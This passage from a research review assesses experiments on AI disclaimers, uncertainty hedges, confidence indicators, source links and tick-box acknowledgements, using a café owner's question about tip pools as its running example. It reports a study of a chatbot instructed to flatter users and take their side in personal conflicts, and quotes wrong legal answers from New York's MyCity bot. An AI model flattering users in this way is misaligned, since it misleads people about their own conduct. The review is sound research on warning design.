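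Both diagnoses fitted each case, so the trial also couldn't test whether the notice helped students tell good advice from bad. It measured only whether they followed the advice, not whether they relied on it too much or too little. The notice may have affected how much effort students made. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the notice explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of those who didn't see it, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = .059).

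### Admission-test questions and jars of beans

The most encouraging result for disclaimers comes from Bo and colleagues' experiment with 400 online participants. It compared plain AI advice with three other ways of presenting it, one of which added a disclaimer at the end. The disclaimer began, "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem", and gave as the reason that the AI might not know the full context. Each participant answered two logic questions from the US law-school admission test and estimated the contents of two jars. The researchers made good and bad advice about equally common.

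The table gives the results without and with the disclaimer. RLR is again the share of helpful advice that people followed, and RSR is the share of harmful advice they resisted. An ARR above 1 means that people followed helpful advice more often than harmful advice. In the jar task, people could move towards the suggested number by different amounts, so Bo and colleagues tried three definitions of following advice, and the table has a row for each.

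| What counted as following | RLR | RSR | ARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions: switching to the AI's option | 0.66 → 0.71 (p = .2) | 0.44 → 0.56 (p = .05) | 1.17 → 1.62 (p = .04) |
| Jars: any real move towards the AI's number | 0.91 → 0.91 (p = .4) | 0.15 → 0.22 (p = .1) | 1.07 → 1.17 (p = .2) |
| Jars: moving more than halfway | 0.80 → 0.74 (p = .2) | 0.39 → 0.47 (p = .1) | 1.32 → 1.38 (p = .4) |
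| Jars: adopting the number almost fully | 0.47 → 0.39 (p = .2) | 0.68 → 0.79 (p = .02) | 1.45 → 1.91 (p = .2) |

On the test questions, people who saw the disclaimer followed 71% of the helpful advice and 44% of the harmful advice. Without it, the figures were 66% and 56%. The gap was 27 points with the disclaimer and 10 without it, so the disclaimer seems to have helped people tell good advice from bad, and not just made them more reluctant to take any. Of the three interventions, only the disclaimer significantly improved the ARR. It was also the only condition in which people's confidence rose less after following bad advice than after good advice (p = .04).

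In the jar task, people mostly moved less towards the advice when they saw the disclaimer. Their weight of advice was significantly lower (p = .03), but on the strictest definition they adopted less of the good advice as well as less of the bad. The ARR did not improve significantly on any definition.

Final accuracy did not differ significantly between advice with the disclaimer and plain advice on either task. Across all four versions, participants got 36.0% of the test questions right on their own and 46.1% after the advice. They would have got 62.1% right if they had always picked the right answer when either they or the AI had it.

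There are good reasons to be cautious about the p = .04 result. The experiment collected only about 200 answers to the test questions for each version of the advice, all to the same two puzzles. As planned in advance, Bo and colleagues also didn't correct for running many tests, and they acknowledge that a correction could change which results are significant. The table alone contains twelve comparisons, and if the disclaimer did nothing, twelve independent tests would have a 46% chance of producing at least one result below .05. These tests overlap, so the real chance is lower, but correcting for the three interventions alone would require a p-value below about .017.

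It is also unclear how the disclaimer would have worked. People can't use a notice that is identical on good and bad advice to tell the two apart, so any improvement has to come from thinking harder. Bo and colleagues suggest that the disclaimer added just enough friction to interrupt a habit of agreeing. But of the three interventions, it changed the time people spent on the advice the least, so any extra thinking it prompted was quick.

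### A tutor that misled its students

A classroom experiment by some of the same researchers points weakly in the same direction. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave students on a university database course a chatbot tutor for a bonus assignment, which 199 of them completed. Students answered the first question alone and could then revise their answer with the tutor's help. For roughly half of the students, chosen at random, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to check their accuracy.

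The tutor handled that question badly. On average, revising their answers lowered students' scores by 0.10 out of 1, while their confidence in the answer rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. Scores fell by 0.05 among students who saw disclaimers and by 0.14 among the others (p = .06). Students with disclaimers also made slightly fewer changes to their answers, 1.04 against 1.26, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = .19). They wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words against 22 (p = .03), perhaps because the reminder prompted them to explain their problem more fully. That would fit the extra explanations given by medical students in Kıyak and colleagues' study, although neither result is strong.

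Bo, Kumar and colleagues conclude that the disclaimers changed students' behaviour, but a p-value of .06 is not enough to establish that. The tutor in the experiment was also unusually bad, so any notice that discouraged students from following it would look useful, even though the same reluctance would lower their marks if the tutor were good.

None of the students mentioned the disclaimers in their comments. Many complained about the tutor's errors, and several asked for citations or links to course material that would make checking easier. One wanted a guarantee that the tutor, not the student, would be responsible for any mistakes. A disclaimer instead places that responsibility on the student, which is much of its appeal to a provider.

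### Lower trust without less influence

A longer disclaimer might work even if a short one does not. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested both in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*. Their first experiment had 603 American adults. Most read a one-sided article, written by ChatGPT and edited by the researchers, in favor of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. A control group read about a retiring radio host. Some readers of the economics article saw ChatGPT's standard disclaimer after it. Others read a 174-word passage before it on why AI produces biased and false statements. After a one-minute word puzzle, all participants rated their agreement with claims about the theory and their trust in AI-generated information.

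The disclaimer had no detectable effect on trust or agreement. Spearing and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which, unlike ordinary p-values, can measure support for the absence of an effect. Their data on agreement were 5.8 times as likely if the disclaimer had no effect as if it had one. For trust the ratio was only 1.6, too low to tell whether the disclaimer had an effect. The longer passage did lower people's trust in AI, but they agreed with the article's claims about as much as people who had read no warning.

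The researchers think one likely reason is that readers didn't know enough economics to find the article's flaws. Distrusting AI in general doesn't show them what those flaws are. In a second experiment, telling people that this article was misleading, and why, did reduce its influence.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split in live conversations. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Three groups saw a banner above the chat throughout all eight exchanges. The first group's banner said that the chatbot was AI and not human, the second's said that it might validate users even when they were wrong, and the third's said that it might do so and that this harms relationships. A fourth group saw no banner.

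The plain AI notice had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot, its perceived objectivity and people's willingness to use it again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They did not significantly change how right people thought they were or their willingness to repair the conflict. Flattery of this kind also matters for legal questions, as the allegations in the Nippon Life case illustrate.

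Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a gap between perception and influence, but the gap in their data is smaller than the title suggests. The two explicit warnings reduced people's belief that they were right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, close to the 0.11 reduction in trust in the chatbot's performance. The researchers had set 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect worth caring about, and the confidence intervals for the reductions in that belief extend to 0.19 and 0.20. The experiment therefore rules out a large protective effect from these banners, but not a modest one.

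### Tenancy law and index funds

The test closest to ordinary compliance advice is also one of the oldest. In November 2023, the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organisation that runs policy experiments, asked about 5,000 people to answer questions using a government-style website (*AI chatbots in public services*, 2023). In one task, a landlord wanted to raise the rent by 35% three months into a one-year tenancy, and participants had to say whether the landlord needed their agreement and what they should do next. The other task was about health. Some participants had only the website, while others also had one of four chatbots. Two of the chatbots filled the whole page, and one of those two warned about the risks of AI.

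Flagging the risks did not affect trust in AI. Among people without a chatbot, 46% agreed that AI is trustworthy. Among those with a full-page chatbot, 59% agreed and 77% wanted the government to use AI for problems like these, whether or not the risks were flagged. BIT concludes that encountering a chatbot changes attitudes more than learning about its risks does.

People with access to a chatbot scored lower on the questions than people who had only the website. Those who messaged the chatbot scored higher, but BIT warns that they may have been the more engaged participants. Only about half the people with a full-page chatbot sent it a message. The trial didn't measure whether the flag changed how people responded to a wrong answer, so on tenancy law it provides evidence about trust but not reliance.

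A newer experiment tested a different kind of notice on a financial decision with real money at stake. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two providers of the same imaginary index fund. One charged more per purchase, and the other took a larger share of the final sum. Once a participant had decided how much to invest, one provider paid out more whatever the market did, but participants had to work through the fees to see which. A chatbot promoting the better provider raised the share of people choosing it by 23.6 percentage points, and a chatbot promoting the worse provider lowered that share by 29.3 points.

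Some participants were told that the chatbot came from their bank and that the bank had a financial interest in their choice. The chatbot influenced them as much as it influenced those who weren't told. Disclosing a financial interest should be more useful than warning that "AI can make mistakes", because it gives people a reason to suspect that the advice is biased in a particular direction. But naming the bank may also have made the chatbot seem more official, which could have raised trust by as much as the disclosure lowered it. Greubel and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which telling people that products were sponsored did not significantly reduce a persuasive chatbot's influence either.

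### Why the results differ

Only five of these experiments tested a notice about errors or bias and measured how people responded to the AI's advice or claims.

| Experiment | Where the notice appeared | Could people find the error by thinking? | Effect on reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kıyak and colleagues, diagnoses | With the feedback on each of three cases | No, both answers fitted | None detected, wide interval |
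| Bo and colleagues, test questions | In the advice | Yes | ARR improved (p = .04) |
| Bo and colleagues, jars | In the advice | Partly | Less movement, ARR not significantly better |
| Bo, Kumar and colleagues, tutor | At the end of replies | Yes, with course knowledge | Smaller loss of marks (p = .06) |
| Spearing and colleagues, article | Once, after the article | Not without knowing economics | None |
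| Ibrahim and colleagues, conflicts | Banner throughout the chat | Partly | None detected, small effect possible |

Participants' initial trust in the AI probably explains some of the variation. The medical students switched to the AI's answer about 15% of the time, while Bo and colleagues' participants followed harmful advice on the test questions 56% of the time when they saw no disclaimer, so there was much more over-reliance for a disclaimer to reduce in the second group. But low trust may not be the whole explanation, because the disclaimer may have helped the database students even though they rated their trust in chatbots' accuracy at only 3.15 out of 7 before they started.

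The task seems to matter more. A disclaimer can at best prompt a second look, which helps only if the person can find the error by looking. Someone who rereads a logic puzzle can spot the bad step, and a student who has attended the lectures may recognise a false claim about databases. Rereading an ambiguous medical case or an article full of unfamiliar economics doesn't help. This explanation fits the table fairly well, though with so few experiments many others would too. If it is right, disclaimers are less likely to help with compliance advice. The café owner can't work out by thinking harder that federal law keeps managers out of the tip pool, so she has to look it up.

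We can't separate the effects of wording and placement on this evidence. Both experiments with ChatGPT's short notice found no effect. The two with hopeful results used a longer sentence, placed inside the reply and written in the AI's voice, that told people to verify the answer for their particular problem. The difference could come from the wording, the position, the tasks or chance. Todkar varied only the position and found no significant difference, but this result covers only self-reported influence. Ibrahim and colleagues varied only the wording and found that stronger wording lowered trust but did not detectably change influence.

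If a disclaimer's position does matter, providers have been moving in the wrong direction. Medical disclaimers have almost disappeared from models' replies, while apps have kept the fixed notice, the kind that Kıyak and colleagues and Spearing and colleagues tested.

The experiments also probably overstate the effect of disclaimers, because nearly all participants saw the notice in a short session, often knowing that researchers were watching. Any effect would weaken as people got used to the notice. But many participants had presumably seen ChatGPT's notice many times already, so in the two trials that used it, the effect may have worn off before the trial began.

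### The 2026 review

Blanchard and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in June 2026 after reviewing 18 studies of how people handle AI errors. They found that general warnings are among the easiest measures for an organisation to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects. Features that make checking easier, such as source citations, worked better. They advise organisations not to assume that a notice will make users sceptical or lead them to check anything.

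The verdict on general warnings rests on only three of the 18 studies, those by Kıyak and colleagues, Spearing and colleagues, and Bo and colleagues. The study by Bo and colleagues doesn't fit that verdict very well. Blanchard and colleagues cite it as the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour, yet on the test questions the plain disclaimer was the only intervention that significantly improved appropriate reliance. It did better than highlighting uncertain words and better than advice that made people work out the answer for themselves. It is fair to call the evidence "mixed", but this experiment makes "weakest" harder to defend.

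Blanchard and colleagues classify all three experiments as studies of reliance, not of verification. This is a serious gap, because the notices tell people to check the advice. Bo and colleagues asked participants not to consult outside sources, so that outside information wouldn't affect the measures of reliance. A participant who took "remember to verify this information" literally would have broken the rules of the experiment. The café owner is free to open the Department of Labor's fact sheet, and a disclaimer that led even one user in ten to do so could be worth having. We can't tell from these experiments whether disclaimers have that effect.

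The review also includes no study that varied the subject of the question to see whether people scrutinise some kinds of answer more than others. Todkar's survey varied the subject two months later, with "This is general information, not financial advice" on the passages about money. Participants rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.27 out of 5 for finance, 3.23 for health and 3.24 for AI. These ratings have the same problem as the 3.12 rating that people gave to a disclaimer they never saw. The survey also had no passages about law or tax.

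## Specific warnings, source links and required acknowledgement

A general disclaimer leaves the café owner to work out which of the assistant's answers are wrong. A provider can strengthen it by attaching the warning to the doubtful answer, perhaps with a link to the rule, or by requiring her to do something, such as tick a box, before she can continue. Warnings about particular answers have reduced over-reliance in some experiments, but people usually rejected more good advice as well. Links to sources have done better on that trade-off, but most people don't open them. Two impressive experiments support required acknowledgement, but they were about T-shirts, not compliance advice.

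### Hedging a particular answer

The simplest specific warning is a hedge at the start of an answer that might be wrong. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested this with 404 people, who each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine and could search the web. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers, with links, from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four questions and wrong on four. In one of these three groups, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The third was a control group that saw no hedges.

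| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Correct, all questions | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |

The first-person hedges ("I'm not sure") significantly lowered agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. The impersonal ones had smaller effects in the same directions, which could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues conclude that the precise wording matters, but their evidence for this is weak. The only significant difference between the two wordings was that people were less willing to use the system in future if it said "I'm not sure". When the researchers compared hedged with unhedged answers within each group, the impersonal wording reduced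 agreement more (from 85% to 71%) than the first-person wording did (from 80% to 73%).

The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others. The hedges seem to have worked by prompting people to check other sources. People in the group shown first-person hedges said they had done their own web search for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. The people without AI did best, and they searched the web for 93% of the questions.

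The table makes hedging look free, since people who saw hedges did no worse when the AI was right. The cost appears in the comparison between hedged and unhedged answers. When the AI was right, a first-person hedge lowered accuracy from about 93% to 89%, and an impersonal one lowered it from 95% to 83%. When the AI was wrong, accuracy rose from 44% to 52% and from 33% to 48%. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, a hedge is worth having only where the share of wrong answers is above this threshold:

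threshold = loss when the AI is right / (loss when the AI is right + gain when the AI is wrong)

That gives about 31% for the first-person hedge, 3.7 / (3.7 + 8.4), and 43% for the impersonal one, 11.7 / (11.7 + 15.2). The inputs come from an exploratory analysis, so the real thresholds could be much higher or lower. Still, these estimates suggest that an assistant that is right nine times in ten shouldn't hedge every answer.

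### Marking words, steps and kinds of question

A reply about tips makes several claims, and usually only some of them are doubtful, so it seems natural to mark those. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared plain AI answers with three ways of showing uncertainty. The study used 192 people and eight hard medical questions, four of which the AI got wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, and a third saw red shading on individual words.

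More detailed displays did not make people more careful. The word shading increased agreement with the AI. The other two displays left agreement unchanged but made people less confident in their own answers. The step-by-step diagram also reduced web searches and use of the links provided. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues think the diagram led people to rely on its scores instead of checking outside sources. That may be right, but the displays differed in form as well as in detail. The diagram was interactive and gave arguments for and against the answer, so people may have felt they had already done some research.

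Word shading also has a technical weakness, because it shows how likely the model was to produce each word. Kim and colleagues point out that this may not be what users mean by uncertainty. A model may split its probability between "boss" and "employer", a choice that doesn't matter to the café owner, yet give a high probability to every word of a false claim about tip pools. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, highlighting uncertain words reduced over-reliance, but it slowed people down and didn't improve appropriate reliance.

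A provider can also attach a warning to a particular type of question. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) recruited 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some worked without AI, and the rest had an AI that the researchers described as 90% accurate. But on 10 of the 30 items, chosen from types such as very short reviews, the AI was right only 20% or 40% of the time. One group with the AI saw a note on those items giving its accuracy for that type.

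People with the notes were more accurate than people without AI on the reviews (95% confidence interval 6 to 22 percentage points) and on the birds (0 to 16 points). They were not significantly more accurate overall on any task than people who had the AI without the notes, though with about 25 people in each group the experiment could have missed a real difference. Blanchard and colleagues write that such descriptions improved error verification and appropriate reliance across all three domains, which is more than these results support.

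The notes clearly helped on only one type of item, two similar woodpeckers. People could tell the birds apart without AI, but the AI's wrong answers misled those who had no warning, and the notes removed that effect. On the fake reviews the notes made no significant difference, even though the task had only two possible answers. Anyone who read that the AI was 20% accurate on a review could have chosen the opposite answer and expected to be right 80% of the time. People apparently find it hard to act on a warning that an answer is probably wrong when they have no view of their own about the right one. The café owner would be in that position if she learned only that the assistant often gets tip questions wrong.

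### When is a specific warning honest?

A provider can put "this may be wrong" on every answer without knowing anything about the AI's errors, but to put the warning on only some answers, it needs a basis for choosing which ones.

Some specific warnings describe the law itself. "Tip rules vary by state," for example, is true however accurate the assistant is. To warn that the assistant often gets a certain kind of question wrong, the provider must have tested enough questions of that kind, and must test again when it changes the model. A hedge on an individual answer usually depends on the model's own confidence. Such a hedge is misleading unless that confidence is lower when the model is wrong.

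*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured this for three models, all now superseded. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, and asked 301 people to judge from the model's explanation how likely each answer was to be correct. Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. It discriminates well if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

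The models scored between 0.75 and 0.78. People reading the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6, so the models' internal numbers contained useful information that the explanations left out. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then had the models open their explanations with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". To simulate an assistant whose wording matched its confidence, they kept only the judgments where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. People became better at estimating how likely the AI's answers were to be right and at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own final answers were no more accurate. When they gave a different answer from the AI, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI had been right on 39% of those questions. Like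 the people judging the fake reviews, they had recognised a doubtful answer without knowing a better one.

An invented example shows how good a model's confidence has to be. Suppose an assistant gets 10% of questions about tips wrong, and its confidence is good enough to flag 60% of the wrong answers and only 10% of the right ones. (A yes-or-no flag with those rates has an AUC of 0.75, counting ties as half.) Then:

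P(wrong | flag) = (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 40%

If 40% of flagged answers are wrong, a flag is worth having by the 31% threshold for first-person hedges, but not quite by the 43% threshold for impersonal ones. If a better model got only 3% of the questions wrong, with the same flagging rates, only 16% of flagged answers would be wrong, and by either threshold the flag would lose more right answers than it saved. Warnings therefore have to become more selective as an assistant improves. People might respond more strongly to flags that had proved reliable than they did to hedges placed at random, which would move the thresholds.

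In the first version of the example, about 5% of unflagged answers are still wrong, so the absence of a flag shouldn't look like a guarantee that an answer is correct.

Users may also misread an honest confidence figure. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight AI users about what a chatbot's "confidence" meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". If the café owner reads "85% confident" that way, the figure makes her less likely to open the fact sheet.

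The same paper reports a much larger experiment on factuality indicators, which are labels, percentages and source icons that help users judge an answer. In it, 5,151 American adults each rated a screenshot of one chatbot answer about houseplants, physics or a drug dose. Answers marked as high confidence scored 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy, while those marked as low confidence scored 3.62, a difference of about a sixth of a standard deviation. The type of indicator mattered even less, and its effect on trust disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. Trust then fell further among people who had seen a high-confidence marking, so a provider that overstates its confidence may lose more trust later.

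Warren and colleagues measured ratings, not what people would do with the advice, so the experiment provides little evidence about reliance. Users do want such indicators. In the researchers' survey of 1,000 users, 77% said it would be important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about a legal matter.

### Why a link can help where an explanation misleads

AI assistants nearly always give reasons for their answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasons help people spot mistakes. They gave 308 people trivia questions that most people get wrong and showed each person eight AI answers, half of them wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

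| What came with the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People agreed so often with bare wrong answers because the researchers had picked questions whose wrong answers sound plausible.)

Explanations raised agreement whether the AI was right or wrong. On average, sources on their own raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, a better result than any of the hedges achieved. For a chatbot that already gives explanations, the relevant change is the smaller one from the second row to the fourth. Agreement with wrong answers fell by 6 points, and more than three-quarters of people still accepted them. A provider could remove the explanation and keep the links, but on these figures that would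 produce more correct answers only if the assistant were wrong more than about 43% of the time.

An explanation can mislead because it comes from the same model as the answer, so the same mistake can shape both. For example, "Managers who serve customers are doing tipped work, so they can share the tips" sounds reasonable, but the conclusion is wrong. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation makes an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate, while a source makes it easier to check. The Department of Labor wrote its fact sheet independently of the chatbot's answer, so the fact sheet can contradict it.

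People can sometimes spot a mistake from the explanation. One answer in the experiment was that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but it gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. Only three explanations had such contradictions, so the particular questions may account for some of the difference. A wrong answer about tip law could easily contain no such contradiction.

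Links help most when people open them, but 189 of the 308 participants never did. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source gave the correct answer 37% of the time, against 24% for those who had links and ignored them. More careful people probably open more links, so the links may not account for the whole difference, and 63% of those who opened a source still ended up wrong. The rate of opening sources was 64% in a preliminary study, where 16 people thought aloud while researchers watched, but only 26% in the main experiment. A café owner working alone is unlikely to check sources more diligently than the participants in the main experiment.

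### When the cited rule does not support the answer

The sources in that experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that bad sources might make an answer look more trustworthy than it is.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, provide some support for that worry. They had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer. Answers came with zero, one or five citations, and for some participants the citations were random links from other people's questions. The researchers report that citations raised trust even when they were random, although real ones raised it more. One citation raised trust as much as five. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, just under 10%. The experiment measured trust, so it doesn't show that anyone acted on a badly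 cited answer.

People can also believe they have checked the sources when they haven't. In the 2024 experiment on hedging, participants said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for roughly two-thirds of the answers, but they clicked on a link for only about a third. One participant told Kim and colleagues that a link's title agreeing with the AI was enough to accept the answer.

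If the café assistant gives its wrong answer and links to the federal fact sheet, the owner may see an official page about managers and tips and take it as confirmation. If she opens it, she will find the example of Cheng, which contradicts the answer. The case is harder when the source is accurate but doesn't settle her question, for example when the federal page supports the answer but her state has a stricter rule. Professional tools also cite sources that don't support their answers. Magesh, Surani and colleagues counted such answers among the errors of legal research products designed to look up documents before answering.

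A provider can reduce the risk by quoting the source passage next to the claim and naming the jurisdiction the passage covers. Several of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred excerpts to bare links because excerpts take less effort to check. Someone still has to check that the passage supports the claim, since a quotation that doesn't will probably reassure people even more than a link does.

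### One caveat in three forms

Suppose the assistant has just told the owner that managers who serve customers may share in the tips. The caveat under the reply could take any of these forms:

- **General:** "AI can make mistakes. Check important information."
- **Specific:** "I'm not sure this is right for your managers. Tip rules often treat managers differently from other staff, and your state's rule may be stricter than the federal one."
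- **Specific, with a link:** the same two sentences, then "Before you share out the tips, compare your managers' duties with the test in the Department of Labor's Fact Sheet #15B, and check your state labor department's page on tips", with a link to each.

The trials of general warnings mostly found no detectable effect. For specific warnings without a source link, the best guide is the research on failure descriptions, which suggests that such a warning would help an owner who already partly knew the rule. Other owners might reject the AI's answer without knowing what to put in its place. Cabrera and colleagues recommend that a warning cover both whether to override the AI and how, but a specific warning without a link covers only whether to override it.

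The version with links most closely resembles the hedging experiment, in which people saw an expression of doubt and links and were free to search. The experiment on sources also supports it. Neither experiment asked people about their own business or used questions about legal rules, although the preliminary study for the experiment on sources included some legal questions, such as whether collecting rainwater is illegal in Colorado. None of these trials compared all three forms.

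An assistant that could write a specific warning explaining why managers are a special case could probably have given the right answer. In practice, the provider would be more likely to attach the warning by topic, to every reply about managers and tips. The warning would then be about the law and wouldn't depend on the model's confidence, but owners who asked often would see it on both right and wrong answers.

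### Retyping the notice and ticking a box

A provider can also require users to acknowledge the caveat before continuing. The best evidence comes from trademark law, where courts have long doubted that a notice such as "not affiliated with the university" stops shoppers from being confused. In two experiments, reported in *Can Disclaimers of Affiliation Dispel Trademark Confusion?*, Beebe, Germano and Steckel (2026) showed 800 people a web page selling a T-shirt with an old University of Notre Dame logo. They counted as confused anyone who thought the university had made, sponsored or approved the shirt, or was otherwise connected with it.

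| What people saw | Confused, first experiment | Confused, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 71% | 73% |
| Notice in small print | 29% | 28% |
| Short notice in bold capitals | not tested | 36% |
| Small print, then a statement with a box to tick | not tested | 9% |
| Small print, then a statement to retype | 8% | 3% |

Ticking a box worked almost as well as retyping. No shop would ask its customers to retype text, and participants could copy and paste it instead. These effects are very large, but there are several reasons not to expect them from a chatbot.

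The groups that had to acknowledge the notice also saw it twice. No group saw the second statement without having to tick or retype it, so the experiments can't separate the effect of acknowledgement from the effect of repetition. The second statement was also fuller, denying that the shirt was "put out by, affiliated or connected with, or approved or sponsored by" the university, and the survey then asked about those same points.

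More importantly, the notice contained the answer to the question people were about to be asked, which is probably why small print alone cut confusion by more than 40 points. The bold notice stated only that the shop was using the logo without permission, and it did no better than the small print. "AI can make mistakes" contains even less information. The café owner can tick a box to confirm that she has understood it and still know no more about tip pools. A tick-box should therefore help more with a specific warning than with a general one, although none of these experiments tested either on AI advice.

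The effect may also fade. Beebe and colleagues tested a single exposure and warn that if such boxes became common, shoppers might click them without reading. That seems likely for an assistant people use every day. A box on the first visit, like the onboarding screens of the British government's assistant, GOV.UK Chat, avoids some of the repetition, but users see it before they have a particular answer to doubt.

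There is even less reason to expect click-through consent, where a user must accept a provider's terms before using the service, to affect reliance. Participants in the T-shirt experiments had one sentence to read, whereas terms of service run to many pages, with the line about professional advice somewhere in the middle. The click gives the provider a record that the user accepted the terms, but it is poor evidence that she read them, and these experiments don't show that it changes how she uses an answer.

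Other required actions take more thought. One is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's, which is more practical for a professional reviewer than for an owner with no view on the matter. Another would be to ask for the facts the answer depends on. Before replying, the assistant could make the owner say whether each manager has a real say in hiring and firing, and which state the café is in. That would take her longer than ticking a box, but her answers would improve both the advice and her attention to it.

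## How businesses and the public act on AI answers about real rules

Most trials of caveats have used puzzles, trivia or medical cases. The evidence on real legal rules comes mainly from one set of rating experiments, two government chatbots and posts on Reddit. It suggests people are quite willing to act on an AI's answer about the law, and few of them mention checking it first. The evidence on the effect of caveats is much weaker, because hardly any studies have compared people who saw one with people who didn't. The Behavioural Insights Team's tenancy trial made that comparison, but it measured whether people trusted the answer, not whether they acted on it.

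### A lawyer's advice and an AI's

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) asked people living in the UK how willing they would be to act on legal advice from ChatGPT or from a lawyer. They prepared 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, inspired by real ones from a Reddit forum. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, answered all 18, and three lawyers each answered the questions in one area. Each participant read nine answers from each source and rated from 1 to 9 how much they would "feel confident acting on the advice provided".

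In the first experiment, half of the 100 participants were told who had written each answer. The second experiment repeated the version in which participants were not told, with 78 new people.

| | Participants | ChatGPT's advice | Lawyers' advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, author not named | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 0.49 (p < .001) |
| First experiment, author named | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 | 0.12 (p = .28) |
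| Second experiment, author not named | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 | 0.26 (p = .002) |

People who weren't told who wrote the advice preferred ChatGPT's by a small margin. Among those who were told, the preference mostly disappeared because they rated the lawyers' advice higher, rather than ChatGPT's lower. European law will require that users be told when they are dealing with an AI, but in this experiment that knowledge didn't make people noticeably warier. The evidence that labeling the source changed the gap in ratings is weak (p = .04, Bayes factor = 1.6). In a third experiment, 110 people tried to tell the two kinds of advice apart and did only slightly better than chance (AUC = 0.59).

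Schneiders and colleagues didn't test a disclaimer. They also didn't check whether the advice was right, so a high rating could reflect over-reliance or good judgment. Some of the answers they reproduce are worrying. One person asked about a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT explained what that section prohibits, while the lawyer presumed that the ticket came under the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984. Another person's council had rejected a coloured metal fence. ChatGPT recommended complying, but the lawyer replied that the general planning rules limit a fence's height, not its colour or material, unless the property is somewhere like a conservation area. Each participant saw only one of the two answers to a question, so they had no way to see on screen that the two disagreed.

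The researchers suspect that people may have mistaken difficult language for quality. ChatGPT's answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words against 170, but scored as harder to read. This explanation is a guess. Rating an answer on a screen is also different from making a decision about one's own fence.

### New York's chatbot for business owners

New York City's chatbot gave business owners answers that could have got them into serious trouble. The city launched it as part of its MyCity online portal in October 2023, according to press reports, or in September, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). The city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages", but a note warned that the bot "may occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content".

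In March 2024, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY showed that the bot was telling owners that illegal practices were allowed. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that the bot said businesses could take their workers' tips, a cruder version of the café owner's wrong answer. It also said that businesses could refuse cash and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. A few days later, Offenhartz (2024) reported in the Associated Press article *New York City's AI chatbot* that the bot was still saying an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment. It also said a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had bitten, as long as it told customers.

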